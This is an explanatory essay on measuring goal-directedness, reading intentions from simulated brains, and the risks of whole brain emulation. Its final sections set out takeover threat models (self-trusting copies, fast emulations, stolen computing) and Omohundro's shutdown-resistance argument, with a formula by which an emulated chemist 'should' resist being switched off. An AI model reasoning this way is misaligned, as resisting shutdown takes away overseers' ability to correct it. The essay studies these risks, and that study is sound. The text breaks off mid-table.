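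The answer depends on which explanations the observer has included. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It looked like a device when the observer considered only agents with a single goal, and like an agent when the observer considered agents that could switch goals. Braitenberg's crossed vehicle would probably count as an agent here, because the devices in the test can detect only the next square. If the observer added a device that turns towards the brighter side, the vehicle would look much more like a device. Orseau and his coauthors accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

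### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking water, but it has no goal, and it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

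Their example is a mouse on an icy grid of three squares. It starts in the middle and aims left or right, but slips the opposite way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. The table shows how two changes to the world would reverse the best choice.

| World | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left |
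|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should start aiming left. On much slipperier ice, it should even aim away from the cheese to slide towards it. A mouse that had only learned to go right would keep going right.

A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Most controllers trained by reinforcement learning also fail once training has ended and their settings no longer change. Kenton and colleagues add that the result is different if the system includes whatever created it. An engineer who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat,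 so the thermostat and its designer together count as an agent.

The equivalent test for a two-wheeled robot is to swap its motor plugs. Braitenberg's crossed vehicle would start to avoid the lamp and never correct itself. A simulated fly with fixed connections presumably wouldn't correct itself either, unless the builder had trained the decoder and let the training continue. In that case, both the ability to adapt and the goal would belong to the training process. A robot would be much more worrying if it learned to steer again after the swap and went back to ramming people's ankles.

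### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that follows Dennett closely, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much assuming a particular goal improves predictions of a system's choices, compared with assuming that it chooses at random.

The calculation has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. It therefore considers a whole range of imaginary agents with the same goal, from hopeless to perfect. An agent in situation $s$ takes action $d$ with a probability that increases with the utility $U$ of the result:

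$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent chooses well. At zero it chooses at random, and at infinity it never makes a mistake. For a given average utility, these are the agents whose choices are otherwise as random as possible, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single choice between $k$ actions, the measure is

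$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{k}$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over what the real system does.

Take a robot that sees a light on its left or right, with equal probability, and turns towards it 90% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for turning towards the light and −1 for turning away. The imaginary agent that predicts this robot best also turns towards the light 90% of the time, which requires $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Then

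$$\text{MEG} = 0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 = -0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368$$

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. A robot that always turned towards the light would get the maximum score of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and this one scores about 53% of that. The table adds the 80% example that MacDermott and colleagues work out. It also includes a signed version of the score, which they mention as an option and which is negative for systems that do worse than chance.

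| Robot | Turns towards the light | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Poor light-seeker | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Good light-seeker | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Perfect light-seeker | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Good light-seeker with its motor plugs swapped | 10% | 0.37 | −0.37 |

The last row shows that a robot fleeing the light can have the same MEG as one seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and that consistently avoiding a light is no more accidental than consistently finding it.

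A Braitenberg vehicle with slightly noisy sensors could easily score 0.37, as could a mouse that plans its route and sometimes makes a mistake. The measure describes only how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how the system produces it. Combining it with Kenton's test would help distinguish the two. After the plugs are swapped, the vehicle's signed score stays at −0.37, while the score of an animal that learned to compensate would rise back towards 0.37.

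MEG also depends on what the observer decides to measure. If the supposed goal is to make whatever movements the system makes, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. If the observer never thinks of the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, which is easier in a simulated arena than in a living room. MacDermott tested MEG in a small grid world and warns that the calculation may be impractical for anything much larger.

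### Which goal, exactly?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such measures cannot be objective because they only describe how well a particular model fits a system. Some of their objections are technical. In a maze with no cheese, for instance, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. When two mice react to each other, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

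Rajcic and Søgaard's most important objection concerns how narrowly to define a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. They doubt that anyone can tell such goals apart in general without defining them very precisely, which is impractical outside toy examples.

A goal-directedness score means little without the list of goals that the observer considered. An experimenter can still rule out particular goals by changing one thing at a time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach with language models. It first checks what an agent can do, then alters its environment and gives it tasks with several goals. It also examines the network's internal activity, since behaviour alone may fit several explanations.

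To test the robot that rams ankles, the experimenter could roll a dark ball across the floor. If the robot rams the ball just as readily, "it attacks low, moving objects" predicts its behaviour better than "it attacks people". The experimenter could test whether the robot is hostile to its maker by having the maker and a stranger wear the same shoes and trousers and walk past it in the same way. If the robot hit both equally often, there would be no evidence of hostility to the maker in particular. If it hit the maker more often, the experimenter should first check for a difference in height or gait that the camera could detect.

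## Can an intention be read from simulated neurons?

People watching a robot ram ankles can explain its behaviour in several ways, but its builder can also examine the activity in its simulated brain. If the robot intends to ram ankles, and so has a lasting commitment to doing so, some pattern of activity should appear before the ramming starts, and changing that pattern should change what the robot does.

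### Rewinding a brain

In living animals, neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons, and they have even less control over what the neurons do. Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out in *The embodied brain* (2026) that light can control small groups of neurons and drugs can affect whole regions, but researchers mostly cannot impose a chosen pattern on a large network. In a simulation that includes the body, researchers can in principle read and change any variable and run "what if" versions of the same event.

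A snapshot of a simulated fly brain takes little space. At four bytes per number, the voltages and inputs of all 166,691 neurons in the male map take up about 1.3 MB, and the snapshot also needs a record of the spikes still travelling between cells. If the builder saves the state of the random number generator too, a run restarted from the snapshot will repeat exactly. If the builder then restarts it with one neuron silenced, any difference must come from the silencing. A living animal never returns to exactly the same state, so no experiment on one allows this comparison.

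Computing time limits how many of these experiments a builder can run. The graphics card in *Fly Rig Anatomy* needs 14 ms to compute 20 ms of activity. At that speed, silencing each neuron in turn and replaying one second of activity each time would take about 32 hours. Doing the same for every pair would take about 300 years. Testing pairs can matter because silencing one neuron may have no effect if another can perform the same function.

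The builder loses part of this advantage when the robot is in a real room, because nobody can rewind the room. The builder can replay the recorded camera images, but only until the intervention changes how the robot moves. After that, the camera would have recorded different images.

### How to look for an intention

Suppose that a simulated robot approaches an ankle many times, sometimes ramming it and sometimes driving past. The builder could train a classifier, a program that predicts which of the two will happen from the neurons' activity half a second earlier. (The classifier only observes, unlike the decoder that moves the body.) If $x_i$ is the number of spikes from neuron $i$ in a short period, a simple classifier calculates

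$$P(\text{ram}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} \qquad\qquad s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the recorded approaches as well as possible. The builder then tests the classifier on approaches that were not used in training.

The classifier could predict ramming accurately without detecting an intention. It may have picked out neurons that respond to the sight of an ankle, and their activity would predict ramming even if the robot had only a reflex. In a simulation without randomness, the complete state of the brain, body and surroundings determines everything that follows, so perfect prediction is possible in principle whether or not the robot plans anything.

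The builder can then test whether the activity causes the ramming. If the classifier gives a 90% chance of ramming, $s$ is about 2.2. The builder can return to the snapshot and change the spike counts until $s$ is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance. If the robot now drives past, the original activity probably helped cause the ramming. For comparison, the builder should make an equally large change that leaves $s$ the same. Vinograd and colleagues made a similar comparison in mice by stimulating neurons that did not belong to the line attractor.

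The neurons that carry a reflex from the camera to the wheels would also pass this test, because interrupting them stops the ramming. To tell a reflex from an intention, the builder has to find out what the activity represents and how long it lasts.

| Change during the experiment | Reflex | Intention to hit the ankle |
|---|---|---|
| The ankle moves from left to right | The activity follows the ankle's position | Some activity stays the same while the steering changes |
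| A screen hides the ankle for ten seconds | The activity fades | The activity lasts and guides a search |
| The robot hits the ankle, which stays in view | The activity continues | The activity ends because the robot has reached its goal |

Shiu and colleagues' model would fail the second test because only runaway activity could last ten seconds in it, and such activity would not guide a search.

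### What researchers have read in people and monkeys

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to note where a dot moving around a clock face was when they first felt the urge. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity began before the moment they reported. Later researchers have questioned what this change means and how accurately people can time an urge.

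Brain scans gave earlier but weak predictions. In 2008 Soon and colleagues predicted which of two buttons a person would press up to ten seconds before the person was aware of choosing, but with only about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In 2011 Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman predicted decisions to move more accurately, using electrodes inside the brain. With recordings from 256 neurons in the frontal lobe, they could predict an approaching decision with over 80% accuracy 700 ms before the time people reported feeling the urge to move.

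In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied a man with paralysed hands who had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. When he tried to close his hand, a decoder recognized the attempt and electrodes on his arm stimulated the muscles to close it. This worked in 89.2% of attempts, and the system never opened the hand by mistake. On average, he reported intending to move 71 ms before he felt the movement. The neurons' activity rose at about the moment he reported the intention, give or take 120 ms.

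Because the man's brain could no longer control his hand directly, the researchers could separate the intention from the movement. When he intended to move but the system left his hand still, the recorded activity peaked at 5 to 8 Hz. When the system moved his hand without his intending it, the activity peaked at about 20 Hz, after the movement had started. A classifier based only on strong activity in this area would therefore label the unintended movement as intended. A robot's builder could make the same mistake with neurons that respond when somebody pushes the robot.

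Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice* describes a participant with an implant in her posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements. Activity there rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before she reported an urge to move. But the rise was part of a longer response that began when she first chose to do the task. That earlier choice is closer than the urge to an intention in the sense used here, because it committed her to moving later.

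Researchers at Stanford combined the activity of neurons in two motor areas of monkeys' brains into a "decision variable" that predicted a choice well before the monkey moved. They could follow this variable as the monkey decided, and they influenced some choices by briefly changing the moving dots it was judging, which shows that the decision was still open to new evidence. The experiment is weaker evidence that the recorded neurons cause the choice, because the researchers changed what the monkey saw, not the neurons directly. More direct evidence comes from people who reported an urge to move when surgeons electrically stimulated frontal or parietal areas.

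Researchers can also read some private thoughts that involve no movement. *Brain-reading device is best yet at decoding ‘internal speech’* (Naddaf, 2024) describes implants that identified words two people spoke only in their minds. In Wandelt and colleagues' real-time tests of these implants, average accuracy was 79% for one person and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight possible words.

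All these methods choose from a short list of options, and the researchers know the right answers because they gave an instruction, asked the person or saw the movement. A simulated fly can't describe its plans, so its builder can label the recordings only with what the robot went on to do. If the robot has never carried out a plan, there would be no examples of it to train a classifier on.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

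Even complete access to a system may not reveal how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so their conclusions were easy to check. Other researchers had already photographed its wiring under a microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run old video games.

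Jonas and Kording treated three games as three behaviours and removed one transistor at a time to see whether each game would still start.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Some games start and others do not | 385 |

Some transistors in the last group were necessary for only one game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and only one of the three games happened to need that transistor while starting up. A researcher might mistake one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor", but no transistor in the chip is specialized for Donkey Kong.

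Other methods were also misleading. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting it. A summary of the whole chip's activity picked up two important signals, the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory, but these explain little about how the chip processes information.

The same thing could happen with "aggression neurons". Suppose a researcher silences each neuron in a simulated fly in turn and finds one that is necessary for lunging but not for walking or feeding. It might help to produce an aggressive state, or it might only help the fly rear up on its hind legs. It might also be necessary for climbing, which the researcher didn't test. Chance is another problem. Across 166,691 neurons, a statistical test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time would pick out about 1,700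 that have no effect.

The evidence from living animals is stronger, because stimulating P1 neurons in flies or VMHvl cells in mice starts attacks. But P1 neurons also promote courtship, so "aggression neuron" is only shorthand for what a cell did in particular experiments.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and that their test might have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. A builder also doesn't need to understand a whole system to make it safer. Removing a Donkey Kong transistor does stop Donkey Kong from starting. Similarly, silencing a neuron that is necessary for ramming might protect people, even if the builder doesn't know what the neuron normally does. The builder would have to test this in many situations, because the robot might still ram people without using that neuron.

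### Different circuits, same behaviour

Reading a simulation's neurons may also mislead us about how the original animal's brain works. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit that moves part of a lobster's stomach. They used three model neurons and seven synapses, with five or six versions of each, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

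About 20% of the circuits produced bursts of activity in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range measured in 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits passed. Among those circuits, every synapse but one ranged in strength from zero to the highest value tested. A researcher who found a circuit with the right rhythm would therefore have little reason to think its settings matched those of a particular lobster.

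Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a large collection of models can show how much real circuits vary. An experiment with living cells supports part of the original conclusion. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected crab neurons to a simulated partner and adjusted the connections. Neurons with quite different electrical properties could produce similar rhythms if the connections were set to suit each neuron.

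Circuits that normally behave alike may respond differently to a disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic circuit. The resulting shift in rhythm can reveal connection strengths that are not apparent from the undisturbed rhythm. A simulation controlling a robot might therefore match the animal in every ordinary test and still do something unexpected when a sensor fails.

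Researchers can also be misled about lasting states. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built two artificial networks that could both remember an input. One had a line attractor, in which activity stays wherever an input pushes it, as Nair and colleagues found in aggressive mice. The other passed the signal along a chain of stages and lost it after the last one. They recorded 5% of each network's neurons and fitted a model to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to have a line attractor, because their slowest-fading pattern of activity lasted over 64 times as long as the next slowest. The chain network had no such pattern.

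Qian and colleagues recommend testing whether an apparent attractor is real by changing the neural activity directly, as Vinograd and colleagues did in mice. But a robot built from the fitted model of the chain would have the attractor, so an input that a living animal would soon forget could affect the robot for much longer.

Knowing the connectome narrows the range of activity the neurons could produce. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons researchers must record before they can predict the rest. They used one artificial network as the "brain" and built a second with the same wiring but without the properties of the individual neurons. They then adjusted the second network until it matched recordings from a few neurons in the first. With enough recordings, the second network also predicted the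 activity of the other neurons well above chance, but it failed to do so without the wiring.

The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, but not on the size of the network. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that the activity of every neuron is a mixture of $K$ shared signals:

$$x_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ik}\, z_k(t)$$

If $K$ is 3 and the mixing weights $a_{ik}$ are known, recordings from three suitable neurons are enough to work out the three signals $z_k$, and from them the activity of all the other neurons, however many there are. In practice nobody knows the weights, but the wiring limits what they can be.

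Arani (2019), in *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, found a less favourable result without a connectome, for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Reproducing what the network did required recording many of its neurons at once, though considerably fewer than all of them. Repeatedly recording small random groups also worked surprisingly well.

Some models based on wiring already make good predictions about living flies. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the fly's visual wiring and trained it to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with 26 earlier studies. Biological detail can also help a model predict the effects of interfering with a brain. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, standard networks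 fitted to neural recordings poorly predicted the effects of controlling neurons with light, but predictions improved when the researchers added some biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

When neurons are read to keep a robot safe, the reading only has to be true of the model, not of the animal. The DNa02 neuron, for example, would steer the silent model of Minnick and colleagues the opposite way from a living fly, and the owner of a robot with that model needs to know what DNa02 does in the robot. Likewise, an experiment that calms living flies by silencing neurons doesn't show that silencing the same neurons will calm a simulation. The builder has to repeat the test in the complete robot, and again after changing the neuron model, the encoder or the decoder.

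### Would it be a real intention?

Even if a future simulation passed every test in the earlier table, the philosopher John Searle would still have denied that it intended anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols. To people outside, the man seems to understand Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word.

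Some critics replied that the program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined the man operating a system of water pipes, with a valve for each synapse. The man follows instructions about which valves to open, so the water flows in the same pattern as the signals in the speaker's brain, and the right answers come out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

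Searle's argument applies even to a perfect simulation, so adding more biological detail does not answer it. He thought that a program reproduces only the formal pattern of a brain's activity, whereas real thoughts depend on what the brain's biology can cause. He compared this to a simulated rainstorm, which does not make anyone wet. He later added that even the formal pattern exists only for an observer, because nothing in the physics of a computer makes a particular number represent a neuron's voltage. On this view, simulated activity that we read as "hit the ankle" is about an ankle only because we interpret it that way. Searle also thought that adding a body would not solve the problem, because the man in his Chinese room could receive symbols from a camera and send others to motors without knowing that he was controlling a robot.

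Functionalists believe that a state is an intention because of its role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it makes the agent do. They would say that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system, since the man is only one part of it, and a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, replying to Searle in 1980, imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would go on speaking as before, but if Searle was right, the words would at some point stop meaning anything.

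Pylyshyn's example makes Searle's view hard to believe, but it does not refute it. Searle could answer that meaning would disappear, or that a chip passing real signals to real neurons differs from a number in a simulation. The comparison with a rainstorm is also inconclusive, because a simulated calculator produces real answers. The two sides disagree about whether an intention is more like rain or more like arithmetic. A robot body makes the functionalist view somewhat more plausible, because a camera and wheels connect the robot's internal states to the people and objects around it, whether or not anybody interprets those states.

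This disagreement makes very little difference to people near the robot. Searle accepted that a machine might behave exactly like a person without having a mind. If two robots had the same pattern of causes and effects inside them, but one really intended to hit ankles and the other only simulated that intention, both would wait behind the same door and hit with the same force. A classifier would predict their actions equally well, and silencing the same neurons would stop both. Whether the intention is real could still affect whether the robot deserves blame, or whether silencing part of its brain wrongs it.

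## Would a simulated human brain be dangerous?

A faithful copy of a person's brain could plan to harm people, which no fly simulation comes close to doing. It would have the original's memories, motives and foresight, so it could resent its makers, work out what would hurt them and wait for a good moment. It could also describe its plans or lie about them, whereas the builder of a simulated fly has to search its neurons for signs of a plan. Nobody can build a faithful copy of a human brain yet, and estimates of when this will happen differ by decades.

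### How far off is it?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* uses the example of a chatbot trained on somebody's diary to show the difference between imitating a person and emulating one. The chatbot can copy the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event or admit that it didn't.

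Fish and mice come between the fly and the human. Janelia is now applying its methods to two small transparent fish, according to Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026). A mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is much harder to map. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome set out a plan in *Scaling connectomics* for mapping one with electron microscopes. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, summarizes the plan's estimates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Twenty microscopes would run for about five years, and correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost many times more than taking the pictures.

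Schons thinks that newer methods could do this for a small fraction of that price. Researchers can now swell brain tissue to about twenty times its size, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, and better software has cut human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The estimates in the table are Schons's, except for the Wellcome figures.

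| Goal | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's | About $100 million | 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse connectome, Wellcome's plan | $7 billion to $21 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Mouse connectome, newer methods | About $100 million | About 5 years |
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | In the 2030s |
| First human connectome, at current prices | About $100 billion | No date given |
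| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | By the late 2040s |

The last two rows are consistent only if scanning becomes much cheaper, since the map alone would otherwise cost more than the whole emulation. Schons calls his dates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation 20 to 50 years later, which would put it between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

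A map of a mammal's brain would lack the same information as the fly maps, such as each cell's receptors and electrical properties, and that information would be harder to obtain. Chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, but researchers can track only a handful in living animals. Recording neurons directly would help, but light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes cannot resolve individual cells deeper than about 1.5 mm. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the mouse brain. For the rest, modellers would have to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, and nobody can do that reliably yet.

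Large brain simulations already exist, but copying a particular brain is harder than matching its size. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They guessed the connections from brain scans far too coarse to show a single cell, and the model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. A simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses followed in 2025, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Its builders took the biological details from databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy any particular mouse's brain.

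Eon Systems nevertheless announced in March 2026 that it would emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal, according to The Decoder. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* called the timetable ambitious "to put it mildly", because a nine-year project had only just mapped one cubic millimetre of the mouse's visual system, about a five-hundredth of the brain. Stanford instead plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if it works, a model trained to match recordings may be closer to the chatbot with the diary than to an emulation.

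### Copies, speed and stolen computers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of technology, argued in 2010 that emulated brains could be dangerous because software is easy to copy. A company with one emulated engineer could have a thousand by buying more computers. The copies would share memories and values up to the moment of copying, so they would have good reason to trust one another. Some might accept deletion if they knew the others would carry on. Shulman called such groups superorganisms and expected competition to favour them, because an organization whose staff never act against its interests has an advantage over an ordinary one. He feared these groups could override everyone else's wishes, though he also thought they might help solve problems of global cooperation.

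For this to happen, the copies would have to stay loyal even as their experiences made them different from one another. Their owner could help by deleting each copy after a day's work and restarting it from the same saved state. The copies would also have to be cheap enough to compete with people, and governments would have to fail to stop the first organization that used them. Much of the danger would come from the owner, since a dictator with a million copies of one obedient soldier would be dangerous even if the soldier never had a hostile thought.

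The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed more emphasis on speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an emulation that ran 10,000 times as fast as a living brain and could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Police and courts could not respond in time to anything it did.

Present hardware could not come close to that speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that a detailed human emulation would need about 20,000 of the H100 processors that companies use for AI. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms, or 100 microseconds, and the processors need about 11 microseconds to calculate each one. Even if they exchanged signals instantly, the emulation could therefore run at most

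$$\frac{100}{11} \approx 9$$

times as fast as a brain. The post settles on a practical limit of about five. At Bostrom's speed, every step would have to finish in ten billionths of a second, during which light travels only three metres. These are rough figures, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices behind them. Chips designed for brain simulation might do much better, but probably not a thousand times better without a very different design.

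Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg, an emulation researcher, argued that the risk depends on which part of the technology arrives last. If it is computers that are fast enough, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and society will have years to adapt while they improve. If it is the scan or the neuroscience, fast computers will already exist, and people could be running thousands of copies of the first working emulation within weeks. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner.

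Brain emulation may be more dangerous if the hardware is ready before the experimental data, and that is the order in which they are now arriving. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Meanwhile, AI companies are buying enormous numbers of processors for other purposes, and somebody could switch them to running emulations.

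Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger also depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, they decide how many copies run and can take computers away from an emulation that misbehaves. If attackers can easily steal computing time, a hostile emulation, or a criminal who owns one, could run many copies on other people's machines. They thought that publishing the technology openly would make it safer if computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they aren't.

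### Damaged copies and angry ones

The first human emulations will probably have faults, and a faulty copy might be dangerous even if the original person was gentle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane", and it distinguishes two kinds of fault. Errors in how neurons signal from moment to moment may do limited harm, because people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Errors in how the connections between neurons change over hours and days could be worse. In living people, antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect those changes, and can alter mood or memory. A copy with slightly wrong rules for these changes might pass every test at first and become unrecognizable within a month.

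A builder could avoid that drift by keeping the connections fixed, as in the standard fly model. Such a copy could talk sensibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories, so it would resemble a person with severe amnesia. It would struggle to carry out a long plot unless it could write itself notes.

The suffering of damaged copies bears on safety, since a confused or terrified person with access to machinery can hurt people without meaning to. People usually raise this suffering as a moral problem. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared making software that can suffer to deliberately creating disabled infants for research.

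A healthy copy might have a better reason to hurt somebody. It would wake up with a lifetime of memories and learn that a company now owned it and could pause, edit or delete it at will. The original person would be dead, because scanning destroys the brain. That person would presumably have consented, but the copy might not feel bound by that consent after experiencing the arrangement. Prisoners and slaves have rebelled under similar conditions, and a faithful emulation should be about as likely to rebel.

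A grievance would lead to planned harm only if the copy blamed particular people, had some way to reach them, and thought attacking was better than its alternatives. Its makers could reduce this risk by offering it pay, legal protection, a way to complain and the right to stop. Such measures often work on people.

### Would it resist being switched off?

A copied person would want to live because the original's fear of death would be copied with the brain. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines without this fear would also have a reason to stay on, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. A chess-playing robot that placed no value on its own existence would still resist being switched off if it recognized that it can't win games while it is off.

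The argument is easier to test if each part has a symbol. Let $V$ be how much the system values its goal, and $c$ the cost of resisting, including the risk of punishment. Resistance is worthwhile if

$$r\,(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}})\,V > c$$

where $r$ is the chance that resistance works, $p_{\text{on}}$ is the chance of reaching the goal if the system stays on, and $p_{\text{off}}$ is the chance if it doesn't. Take an emulated chemist who wants to see a new medicine finished. She gives it an 80% chance with her help and 30% without, and thinks she has an even chance of preventing the shutdown. Resisting then gains her $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of the medicine's full value, and she should do it unless the cost is higher than that.

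The chemist would resist a shutdown only if she understood what it was, cared about a result that lay beyond it, and had some means of preventing it. She would also have to care little about obeying her employer, since a strong wish to be honest or cooperative would raise $c$. The fly simulations do not meet the first condition, but a human emulation could meet all of them.

If the chemist knows that a saved copy of her will finish the work, $p_{\text{off}}$ rises to 80% and this reason to resist disappears. Her fear of death may remain, but a copy that had come to think of itself as one of many might not resist being switched off. The group would still have a reason to protect its last backup. Stopping a plan shared by a hundred copies would require finding all of them.

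### The case for trusting a copied person

Writing for the Carboncopies Foundation, Wong (2024) argues in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* that an emulation almost certainly won't try to take over the world or destroy it. He says a copy would have ordinary human wishes, and that most people would rather go to the beach than hurt anyone. He adds that few people can stay angry for days, let alone for the centuries that a fast-running copy might experience.

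The best argument that a simulated human brain would be safer than an artificial mind with no human ancestry is that we know far more about what people want and how to tell when they are lying. An organization could also choose to copy somebody with a long record of decency. Schons became interested in brain emulation because he thought it might give AI systems human values, but he is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

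A person's good record may not predict much about their emulation, however, since no one has ever lived as software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and adds that engineers can examine and test a language model far more thoroughly than they can a person. The first emulation may not be of a particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human with nobody's memories and no record to check.

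The economist Robin Hanson agrees with part of the reassuring view. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he predicted that emulations would remain recognizably human and that employers would mostly copy a few hundred unusually productive people. These copies would rely on the same contracts and property rights as everyone else, so robbing ordinary humans would threaten the laws that protected their own savings. But on his account, emulations could still do enormous damage to people's lives without breaking the law. He expected copies to become so numerous that wages would fall to the cost of running one. People who lived by their work would lose their income, though those with investments might grow rich.

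### Do copies add power?

Wong also claims that copying a bad person would not make that person more dangerous. A hundred copies of someone who doesn't understand nuclear physics still wouldn't understand it, and if one copy learned it, the others would not automatically know it.

Copies of a simulated brain would need separate training only if they were made before the original learned the skill. If one simulation spends five years learning physics and its owner then makes a hundred copies, all hundred are physicists. A human organization has to train every member separately. Copies also don't need to be recruited. Many criminal plots fail during recruitment, because each new member might inform the police.

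A group can be powerful without any member being unusually clever. How much the extra copies help depends on how far they can divide the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the gain for $N$ copies that each run at $s$ times human speed, when a fraction $f$ of the work can be shared:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s}{(1-f) + f/N}$$

The table compares each group with one person working alone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each copy costs $40,000 an hour to run at any speed up to five times human speed, and the table uses that figure.

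| Group | Half the work can be shared | 90% | 99% | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
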